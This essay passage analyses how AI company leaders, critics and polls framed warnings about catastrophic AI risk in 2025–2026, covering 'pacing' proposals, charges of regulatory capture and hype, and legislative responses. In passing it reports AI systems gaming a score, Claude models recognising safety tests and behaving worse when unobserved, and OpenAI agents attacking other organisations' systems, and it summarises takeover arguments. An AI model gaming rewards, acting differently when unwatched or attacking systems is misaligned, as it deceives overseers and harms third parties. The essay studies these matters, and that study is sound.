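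The weak point in the case for a careful company building AI is that the company chooses only for itself. If four companies each carry an independent 4% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 15%. Adding a careful fifth company with a 1% risk raises that chance to about 16%. If its example leads the other four to cut their risk to 1% each, the chance falls to about 5%. A careful company therefore makes the world safer only if it changes what the others do, replaces them, or builds AI that can defend against theirs.

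Amodei relies mainly on changing what others do, which he calls a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that after a few such messages those companies almost always take an interest. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, he has a strong interest in the conclusion, and companies that take an interest in a practice may not adopt it. He also concedes that being the leading company speeds up the whole field.

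### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that progress will still seem fast. This reminds readers of the benefits of progress while he asks for time, and it answers people who would hear any talk of slowing as a disguised call for a ban.

He also had to explain why he had not asked for a slowdown before. He thought the pause others proposed in 2023 made little sense because the AI models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are so informative that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one about government. In June he complained that legislation takes years while AI advances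 quickly, and lawmakers could have used extra time in 2023 even if researchers could not.

Amodei asked more of government as the year went on, citing new evidence each time. In January he wanted rules to be "judicious" because they could destroy economic value, and said that anything much stronger would need stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". By June he thought that an Anthropic model's skill at finding security flaws provided that evidence. In September he cited an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on other organisations' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Sympathetic readers will see these changes as a response to the facts, though suspicious ones may wish he had said in advance how much evidence would be enough.

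The plan has three steps, and Anthropic commits to less in the steps that depend on more people. It promised to admit outside evaluators regardless of what anyone else did. Common limits on the speed of progress would need the cooperation of other companies in democratic countries and, in some cases, their governments. Worldwide limits would also need the cooperation of authoritarian governments. In November Anthropic added a small limit of its own, according to a passage quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. Häggström compares the situation to driving in fog near a precipice, where he thinks the driver should stop rather than slow down a little.

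Parekh (2026), writing in the personal newsletter *AI*, adds that Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Waits of 14 days per model would take 26 new frontier models to add up to a year, while waits of 90 days would take just over four. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a "first small step", so the September goal of a year or two depends almost entirely on laws and agreements that don't yet exist.

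Even the word "pace" is ambiguous. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it. Dean Ball, who signed the employees' statement on pacing, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". If progress would speed up tenfold without limits and pacing held the increase to threefold, Ball could call that a slowdown, but a poll respondent who wanted companies to slow down would probably be dismayed to see progress triple.

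LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that people who speak about AI often use a familiar word in a narrow technical sense and benefit from the broader meaning that the public hears. "Alignment" suggests harmony with human values, but in practice it may mean a good score on a limited measure. They add that this can happen without any intent to deceive. Similarly, "pacing" can reassure people who want AI to develop more slowly than it does now, while committing a company only to less acceleration.

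Amodei compares AI to other industries to show that danger and progress can coexist. He notes that bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and says outside evaluators could do the same at AI companies. In June he used cars, aeroplanes and medicines as models because they are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He wanted a regulator for AI like the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees flying in the United States. These comparisons make it look ordinary to support a technology while acknowledging its dangers, since hardly anyone sees a contradiction in flying and wanting aircraft inspected.

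Comparisons with aviation and banking fit some dangers better than others. Engineers made flying safe partly by learning from crashes, but nobody would survive human extinction to learn from it. Bank supervisors also have legal powers, while Anthropic's evaluators rely on the company's permission. Amodei accepts part of this objection. He thinks the most powerful AI may one day resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, and may then need much stricter rules.

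The same June essay combines caution with support for innovation in a less obvious way. Amodei wants stricter rules for AI itself but faster approval for the medicines that AI may help discover, which now take seven or eight years to get through regulators. With medicines, he worries more that regulators will delay progress than that they will miss a danger. A person can be cautious about one technology and impatient for progress in another, and a poll question about "innovation" would not distinguish the two attitudes.

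### Clark, Altman and the employees' statement

Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, made a very different speech from the same position. In October 2025 he told a conference in Berkeley, California, about a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark (2025) said in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that with AI, people turn on the light and find "true creatures". He said some people were spending large sums to convince the public that AI is only a tool.

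Clark defines technology optimists as people who think human-level AI is possible and may come soon, and pessimists as people who think it is impossible. By that definition, someone who expects AI to kill everyone next year is an optimist. He also says he is optimistic about making AI work for people, but much of the speech relies on the first sense. He promises no cures and offers almost no case for continuing to develop AI. He takes for granted that AI companies will spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and asks how everyone should feel about it.

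Much of Clark's speech gives evidence that fear is warranted. In 2016 he and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described an AI that learned to circle, crash and catch fire in a boat-racing game because this scored more points than finishing the race. Clark thinks today's language models have the same fault in a less visible form, because they also optimize a score that only roughly matches what people want. He then urges listeners to demand information from AI companies about jobs, mental health and misaligned systems, saying, "Force us to share economic data".

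In terms of Witte's model, Clark makes it easy for listeners to act but says less about whether the action would work. Published data may help lawmakers write better rules, but data alone will not control a "creature". Amodei's plan is stronger on that point because it would slow the technology directly, though an ordinary reader can do little to bring it about.

Altman combined the two beliefs differently in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a 2023 essay for OpenAI. He warned that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm and argued for releasing a series of gradually more capable systems, so that people and institutions would have time to adapt. Amodei values the time between models because researchers can use it to study them, whereas Altman in 2023 treated releasing them as part of the safety plan. Altman's reasoning works only while each new system is safe enough to learn from.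 OpenAI accepted such a limit in 2025, promising to "halt further development" at a critical level of capability until it had strong safeguards, according to a letter from Senator Bernie Sanders that Mowshowitz reproduces.

Two of OpenAI's research leaders, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, as did Amodei, Clark and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines. The text opens by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" but that this isn't guaranteed, then warns that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI progress, though they did not ask anyone to slow down, because the world "may need the option to buy time".

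People who think a slowdown is urgent and people who hope it will never be necessary can both sign a statement that asks for the option to slow down. The signatories' personal comments reflect this range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race" and wanted countries and companies to coordinate to slow it. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom, with immense benefits and risks.

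Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, endorsed the text but not its tone. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, he put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40%, though he said his figures change from day to day. He disliked the phrase "to realize AI's potential" because avoiding mass death seemed to him a much more pressing reason to slow down. A reader of the joint statement would not have guessed that any signatory thought the danger so great. Putting the benefits first may have made the statement easier to sign while hiding how worried some signatories were.

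### The case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept much of what Amodei and Clark say about how AI works. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they also describe AI as grown rather than built. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, but nobody writes its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process to human evolution, which favoured people who sought energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that a very capable AI could likewise have goals only loosely connected to what its makers rewarded. It would then have little reason to leave humans the resources they need.

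*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares heads, as arguing that keeping humans around is unlikely to be "the most efficient solution" to an AI's problems. This argument does not depend on AI hating anyone. But the institute also thinks superintelligence could do great good if its goals matched humanity's, so it agrees with Amodei that success would be valuable. It wants governments to create an "off switch", the ability to halt AI development worldwide.

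Amodei's objection that clean theories often fail in practice has some force, since Yudkowsky and Soares predict the behaviour of systems that nobody has built. Their best reply is that researchers can only test a system while people can still correct it, but safety matters most once they no longer can. A method that works every time before that point may fail just after it. Amodei reports that one Claude model could recognise some of its safety tests, and that another behaved worse when researchers made it believe it was not being tested. He treats such findings as problems that more time can solve, while Yudkowsky and Soares see them as reasons to think that no one will solve the safety problem at the first attempt.

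The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, is less sweeping. Its signatories wanted a ban until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. Like the employees' statement, the text begins with benefits, saying that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and then distinguishes these tools from superintelligence. A signatory could therefore support much AI innovation and oppose only superintelligence, so it would be a mistake to call that person an opponent of AI.

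Some critics reject AI development for reasons unrelated to extinction. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the institute's manifesto with those of the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies how AI harms marginalised groups. DAIR wants research to start from what communities need, and considers it legitimate to decide against building a system. The benefits Amodei describes would not answer this objection, because DAIR asks who chose the technology and who gains from it, as well as how large the total gain is.

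### The case for speed and the case for calm

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen wrote that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology created (quoted in Oldenburg and Papyshev). On this view, slowing AI is dangerous because faster progress would save people who will otherwise die. He also argues that markets gather knowledge that no regulator has and help people provide for strangers.

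Supporters of this view often dismiss warnings about AI as a "technopanic", meaning alarm about a new technology that is far out of proportion to its dangers. Their best argument is that people have predicted disaster from many inventions that turned out well, and that the victims of delay are easy to overlook because nobody knows their names. Regulators are far more likely to face angry families after approving a harmful product than after blocking a useful one.

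The argument shows that a warning alone is weak evidence of danger, but not that this warning is false. Some alarms, such as those over asbestos and leaded petrol, were right and came too late. A record of past survival is also weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a warning that came true. Andreessen's manifesto treats existential risk as one of the ideas that hold progress back, so he doesn't hold the combined position, though some other accelerationists might.

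Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also reject talk of imminent superintelligence, but they don't share Andreessen's enthusiasm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slow process by which hospitals, courts and factories change how they work. They argue that people can use these delays to find faults and keep control through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

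They expect AI to bring accidents, misuse and greater inequality, and they want society to become more resilient to shocks from any source. They consider catastrophic loss of control too speculative for anyone to estimate its probability usefully. They also warn that restricting AI to a few trusted organisations to prevent it would concentrate power and leave everyone more exposed if one of those organisations failed.

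Narayanan and Kapoor thus reach nearly the same practical conclusion as Amodei, that development should continue with safeguards, while rejecting much of his reasoning. Amodei's report that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 is evidence against expecting AI's abilities to grow slowly, but much weaker evidence about how quickly hospitals and courts will change. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance, however, depends on AI doing its damage through the organisations that adopt it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without being adopted by their victims.

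### Common moves and different defaults

Speakers in every camp describe their opponents as unable to see clearly. Amodei calls some of his opponents quasi-religious, Andreessen calls critics of technology Luddites, and Clark compares people who think AI is only a tool to children who want to go back to sleep. They all also choose precedents that suit their positions, citing aviation to support inspection, splitting the atom to support international control, and electricity to support patience. These comparisons cannot establish which technology AI most resembles, because each one assumes an answer to that question.

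Oldenburg and Papyshev also find that all three manifestos they studied present the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy, whether that is a global off switch, free markets or power for marginalised communities. They call this determinism, which seems too strong, since a doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation is not a fatalist. They also chose only one text for each camp, so other writers in it may argue differently. But the pattern also appears outside their sample. Amodei writes of "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", and Clark tells his audience that they are guaranteed to lose if they deny that the creature is real.

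The speakers differ most on whether people can learn to make AI safe by building it.

| Speaker | Is catastrophe a serious possibility? | Can people learn to make AI safe by building it? | What should happen now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes | Yes, given enough time | Continue, but more slowly |
| Clark | Yes | Probably, though success isn't certain | Continue, and tell the public much more |
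| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes, and nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence | No, because the first failure could be the last | Stop |
| October 2025 call | Yes | Not without broad scientific agreement first | Ban superintelligence but allow other AI |
| Andreessen | No | Yes, through markets and more technology | Go faster |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Too speculative to estimate | Yes, as with other technologies | Continue, and make society more resilient |

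Amodei and the signatories of the October 2025 call both see great benefits and grave danger in AI, but they disagree about what to do while its safety is uncertain. Amodei would keep building unless Anthropic came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The signatories would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe. If experts stayed divided on the question for the next ten years, Anthropic could build throughout under Amodei's rule, while the signatories' rule would prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Amodei's rule also leaves the decision to the company's own judgement. The signatories would leave it to a scientific consensus, but they don't specify how many scientists would have to agree.

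## How politicians and critics received the AI companies' warnings

Amodei's plan leaves Anthropic to decide when AI has become too dangerous to build, so his readers have to judge the company as well as the argument. Many people did so publicly between October 2025 and December 2026. Some called the warnings a political tactic or a sales technique, while others believed them and were angry that the companies kept building AI.

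### How listeners judge a speaker's motives

People tend to trust a speaker who argues against their own interest. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested arguments about law enforcement that they attributed to a criminal or a prosecutor. According to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, the criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement but changed few minds when he argued for leniency.

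Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) distinguished two biases that a listener may suspect in a speaker. A speaker with a knowledge bias has a one-sided view of the facts and sincerely gets them wrong, while one with a reporting bias knows the facts but slants them to please an audience or an employer. In their research, a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment persuaded people more when they had reason to expect the opposite from him, for example because he was addressing supporters of business.

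Critics can suspect an AI company of both knowledge bias and reporting bias. Its staff may have joined because they already thought AI would be immensely powerful, which could skew what they believe. They may also own shares that will be worth more if investors come to agree, which could skew what they say.

When an AI company warns about its own product, listeners can hear an admission against its own interest or a boast, depending on what they think the company gains from it. A food company that admits its soup may be poisonous will sell less soup, but an AI company that admits its model could break into a bank is also telling customers that the model is very good with software. Its warning is therefore less clearly against its interest than the criminal's call for tougher courts.

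Suppose a listener thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or just advertising. If 90% of sincere companies would issue a warning but only 30% of insincere ones would, a warning should raise the listener's confidence that the company is sincere from 50% to 75%. If 80% of insincere companies would issue one, that confidence should rise only to about 53%. Warnings are therefore weaker evidence of sincerity when they are good for business, because more insincere companies would issue them. Actions that an insincere company would find too expensive, such as delaying a profitable product, are stronger evidence.

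Listeners who have examined the evidence on AI for themselves have less need to know why Amodei is presenting it. A Macmillan social psychology textbook describes credibility as a cue that people can use when they aren't thinking carefully about a message.

### A resignation and a share sale

In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned in a post on X and called for a pause. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he accused the company of "gambling with our lives" and claimed that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Amodei published his first essay on pacing shortly afterwards.

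Coxon presumably gave up a great deal of money by resigning, since Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he meant what he said. He condemned the company's conduct but described his colleagues as believers, which supports the company's sincerity, though one engineer's account can't establish what the rest think. The silence of others who left is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic used to put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, according to a forum critique summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*.

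Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf notes that it was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market, and concludes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the two companies treated Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital.

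The warnings began before the share sale, so the sale can't explain why they started. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists a 2023 warning to Congress that AI could help people create bioweapons within two to three years. Four of Anthropic's founders also signed a statement on extinction risk organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The sale could still have affected how often and how forcefully the company issued warnings in 2026, and even before a share sale, a young private company needs investors.

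OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Such a pause is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, provided that it put OpenAI at some disadvantage and that the company had no technical reason to stop anyway.

### Regulatory capture

The most prominent early attack came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser. In October 2025, replying to Jack Clark, who had posted his speech about AI as a "creature", Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*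 (Lee, 2025) describes Sacks's post as an escalation of a frustration that had been building for months.

Clark had asked for little legislation. He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. He also argued that simple rules would help start-ups if small companies were exempt, and that AI should carry the equivalent of the labels on food and medicine. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei also rebutted the charge and that Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder, defended the company.

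State legislation is a better test than any of these statements. Mowshowitz's *AI #138 Part 2* (2025) argues that Anthropic had nothing to do with the origin of the state bills. California's SB 1047 would have made AI companies liable if they failed to take reasonable care and caused damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic demanded a weaker version and even then didn't endorse it. The only state bill Mowshowitz remembered it endorsing was SB 53, California's transparency law, which Sacks himself had praised a week earlier as a possible national model. Anthropic did lobby against a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

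This is strong evidence against Sacks's claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for state regulation, but weaker evidence against regulatory capture in general. A threshold that exempts start-ups protects them, but a company can also use rules to gain an advantage over rivals its own size. Karpf makes this charge, arguing that Amodei wants the government to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little and its competitors more. It might still be a good rule, because a company that had found a useful safety practice would also recommend it to everyone.

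Several people who rejected Sacks's accusation pointed to the risk of making such a speech. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, thought that nobody would publish something that sounded so strange to ordinary readers unless they believed it. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon called it "obvious" that Anthropic's people were sincere. Roon worked for a competitor, so the comment went against Roon's own interest, like the statements Walster and her colleagues studied.

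Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, made a milder criticism than Sacks. He thought AI safety organisations had capable staff but lacked intellectual diversity, and asked how many of those staff put the chance of doom below 10%. In Eagly's terms, he was alleging a knowledge bias rather than the reporting bias that Sacks alleged. Krishnan also imagined somebody in 1997 studying Google's search method and declaring it a biological threat to humanity.

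Mowshowitz replied that practically nobody raised such alarms about search engines, while many people had worried about AI long before it worked. His reply addresses the historical comparison but not the question about staff, since an organisation that attracts people because they fear AI will be full of such people whatever the true risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that parts of the field had relied too heavily on very short timelines and very high estimates of doom.

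### A "hoax" that helps China

By late September 2026, Trump was dismissing talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he also opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage.

The second of these claims is a serious argument, because the American lead would shrink if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't. Amodei's own plan calls for worldwide limits partly for this reason. But a warning can be true even if one response to it would help a rival, and giving that warning doesn't mean someone is working for the rival.

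The word "hoax" also implies that the people giving the warnings know the danger is false. The warnings of 2023 and Coxon's resignation both count against that. Amodei could be mistaken about the danger without having invented it. It would also be odd for him to plan to help China, since he argued publicly in January 2025 for tighter limits on selling it advanced chips.

### Distraction and hype

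Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that existential risk was drawing attention away from present dangers, and that military AI systems "are already used to kill people". She accused the companies of changing the subject because they would rather discuss a hypothetical AI takeover than their data centres, their agents' hacking or their defence contracts.

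The companies have had reason to avoid the subject of defence. Reviewers for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed these bans and began seeking defence partnerships. "Boy oh boy has that changed," the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, says in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

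Evidence that the public has been distracted from present harms is much harder to find. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines appeared to have at most a slight effect on worry about those harms. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about as many Americans wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Data centres had also become prominent in major election races. Amodei himself used a present harm, the attack by OpenAI's agents, as his main evidence in September.

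Shoker's complaint could still be right about journalists and officials, whom Hoes and Gilardi didn't study. Time in a hearing or at the UN Security Council is limited, so a chief executive who spends it discussing superintelligence doesn't have to discuss weapons. Researchers could check by counting the questions lawmakers ask AI executives about each subject before and after a prominent warning.

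Another criticism is that the warnings are hype that promotes the companies' products. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that feeds on hype. The critic accepts a company's boast about what its product can do, but calls the product terrifying instead of miraculous. Vinsel was complaining mainly about academics and journalists, but a company that warns about its own AI makes both the boast and the criticism itself.

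According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center for AI Safety alleged in its announcement of a November 2026 protest against Anthropic that the company warned about AI that improves itself while pitching the same ability to investors as a core advantage. The two statements rest on the same premise, but someone who sincerely believed it would make both, so the overlap can't show which came first. American companies that sell shares must also tell investors about serious risks to the business, so a warning in a share prospectus is weaker evidence of candour than a voluntary one.

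A company can profit from a true warning, but hype normally also involves exaggeration. The charge of exaggeration has become harder to sustain since the hacking incidents of 2026. Those incidents show that a warning about agents attacking other people's computers was more than advertising, though they don't show that AI could kill everyone.

### Who asked Amodei?

Karpf accepts more of Amodei's case than most critics do. He believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, which he would not say of Altman or Musk. He also agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But he objects that nobody gave the head of an AI company the authority to decide how the industry should slow down, and that Amodei could revise his proposals whenever they hindered Anthropic.

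Karpf concentrates on the outside evaluators, whom Amodei had likened to bank supervisors. He notes that they would lack a government's backing and asks who would pay them. He argues that if Anthropic's investors paid them as much as its engineers earn, they would depend on the people they were checking, and that if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He thinks a closer precedent is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before its collapse.

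This objection to voluntary evaluators is persuasive, but it's less fair to Amodei's full position. In his June essay, he had asked for compulsory outside testing and for government power to block unsafe models, which goes well beyond industry self-regulation. Karpf would presumably reply that Anthropic helps to write the rules in either case. He would rather see existing agencies act, and cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan, who thinks the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

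Karpf also observes that readers who think Amodei is "the good AI guy" will see responsible leadership in the essay, while those who think he is a huckster will see more salesmanship. If so, the essay mostly confirms what readers already thought of him, which would limit how much it can persuade them, however good its arguments are.

### The charge of hypocrisy

On 18 November 2026 a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Constantin reports that this was the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The signatories say that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control but is racing to build it first, and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They also accuse the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The organiser was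 the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement on extinction Amodei had signed.

The signatories disagree about almost everything else. Nate Soares wants superintelligence stopped everywhere, while Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, wants AI built faster. The list also includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, the leaders of several PauseAI groups, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's executive director, said in remarks quoted by Constantin that the signatories were all wary of a company that comes to see its own power as good for everyone. Readers can therefore infer a signatory's view of Anthropic from the list, but very little about how much risk that person sees in AI or how fast they want it to develop.

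The best evidence for the charge is that Anthropic went back on a promise in February 2026, when it dropped the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause on its own in some circumstances. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* presents the argument for dropping them, a developer that paused alone would fall behind the others while doing little to reduce the overall risk. The center replies that weaker commitments speed up development, which gives every company a reason to weaken its commitments again.

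Both points are sound. A lone pause may achieve little, as the formal argument about rivals also shows. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and a commitment that lasts only until a rival catches up gives the public little evidence of what the company will do under pressure. It also makes Amodei's later promises less credible, including his statement that Anthropic would stop if it no longer thought safe AI possible.

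According to Constantin, the centre's third allegation is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Mowshowitz's account of SB 1047 supports this, although the same history clears Anthropic of causing the state "frenzy". Sacks's claim that the company pushed for too much regulation and Hendrycks's claim that it pushed for too little can't both be right unless they mean different laws.

Anthropic's defenders can point to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI safety index, where it came first of nine companies and led in five of six categories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Its grade was only a C+, with 2.66 points, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed with 0.65 or less. Tegmark, who chairs the institute, still signed the statement, which is consistent with the ranking because the most careful company in a dangerous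 industry can still be unsafe. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own safety controls.

The warnings could be true even if the people giving them are hypocrites, just as a doctor who smokes can be right about cigarettes. The argument of the signatories who fear AI most depends on Amodei's description of the danger being broadly correct, and they see Anthropic's conduct as a reason to take control of the technology away from it. An accelerationist who thinks the danger is small would see the same conduct as a sign that the company doesn't believe its own warnings.

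### Whether the public believes the warnings

The most direct poll on the companies' motives came just after Amodei's first essay on pacing, when Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Roughly a quarter chose neither.

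Most respondents also agreed with the warning. About 17% thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Trump had already played down such fears, but 60% of people who had voted for him saw at least a moderate risk. No comparable question from before the essay is available, so it is unclear whether the warnings changed anyone's mind.

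Far fewer people accepted the speakers' conclusion that development should continue. Given a choice, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and wanted development paused, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. That 31% and the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk add up to less than 100%, so there may have been nobody in both groups. Quinnipiac's figures, from less than two weeks later, implied that at least 39% of adults were both worried about human survival and in favor of continued development. The main difference between the polls is that Quinnipiac let people choose to slow down, which is what Amodei was proposing.

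People can also believe a speaker's warning without trusting that person with the technology. *Focus Poll · May 2026* (Slingshot Strategies, 2026) quoted Elon Musk calling AI more dangerous than nuclear warheads and asked people whether they trusted him to manage the risk. His warning resonated with many respondents, but most did not trust him, and several pointed out, unprompted, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a CNBC survey that asked about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, but only 35% trusted him, and 69% distrusted Altman. In Britain, three in five people are not fans of the AI giants, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026).

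Reassurance might not serve the companies any better than warnings. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that voters were suspicious when leaders in government and technology said AI's productivity would benefit everyone. Eagly and her colleagues would have predicted this, because listeners expect an AI company to promise shared prosperity.

Citing other people's warnings may also be a poor substitute for explaining the risk. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that the researchers failed to make a plausible case for worrying about catastrophe when they cited warnings as the reason in a first round of tests. Yet respondents supported all six of the safety policies they were shown, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. A politician who wants those policies may not need to convince voters that AI could kill them.

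### What governments did next

On 29 September 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. He also issued an executive order that day directing federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the term for AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House announced deadlines, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

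Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, but none had become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
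| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the closest to what Amodei requested, and its government evaluators would address much of Karpf's objection to voluntary evaluation. However, most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Karpf's criticism applies more to the accord, because the companies hire the auditors.

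The companies' warnings may have helped prompt politicians to act. The timing fits, and both the accord and OpenAI's public statements call for independent auditors. But the hacking incidents, the polls and the approaching midterm elections also gave politicians reasons to act. The government began evaluating some companies' models before the warnings of 2026, through an agency that President Biden created in 2023. Trump was still calling the danger a hoax in the month he signed the accord.

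A lawmaker's account of why they wrote a bill would be better evidence of influence, as would an early draft that changed after a company's essay appeared. The companies' lobbying on these three proposals could also help settle the dispute about their motives. It would be hard to accuse a company of seeking regulatory capture if it supported the version that burdened it most. Critics' claims would be confirmed if a company praised regulation in public while working to weaken each bill.

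## Warnings by scientists about nuclear power, gene splicing and mirror life

The AI companies' 2026 warnings are too recent for anyone to know what they will lead to. Nuclear power and gene splicing have longer histories. In both fields, people who wanted the work to continue warned publicly that it could do terrible harm, and historians can trace what then happened to research, rules and public opinion. A third warning, from 2024, was about mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody has made yet.

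### Atoms for Peace

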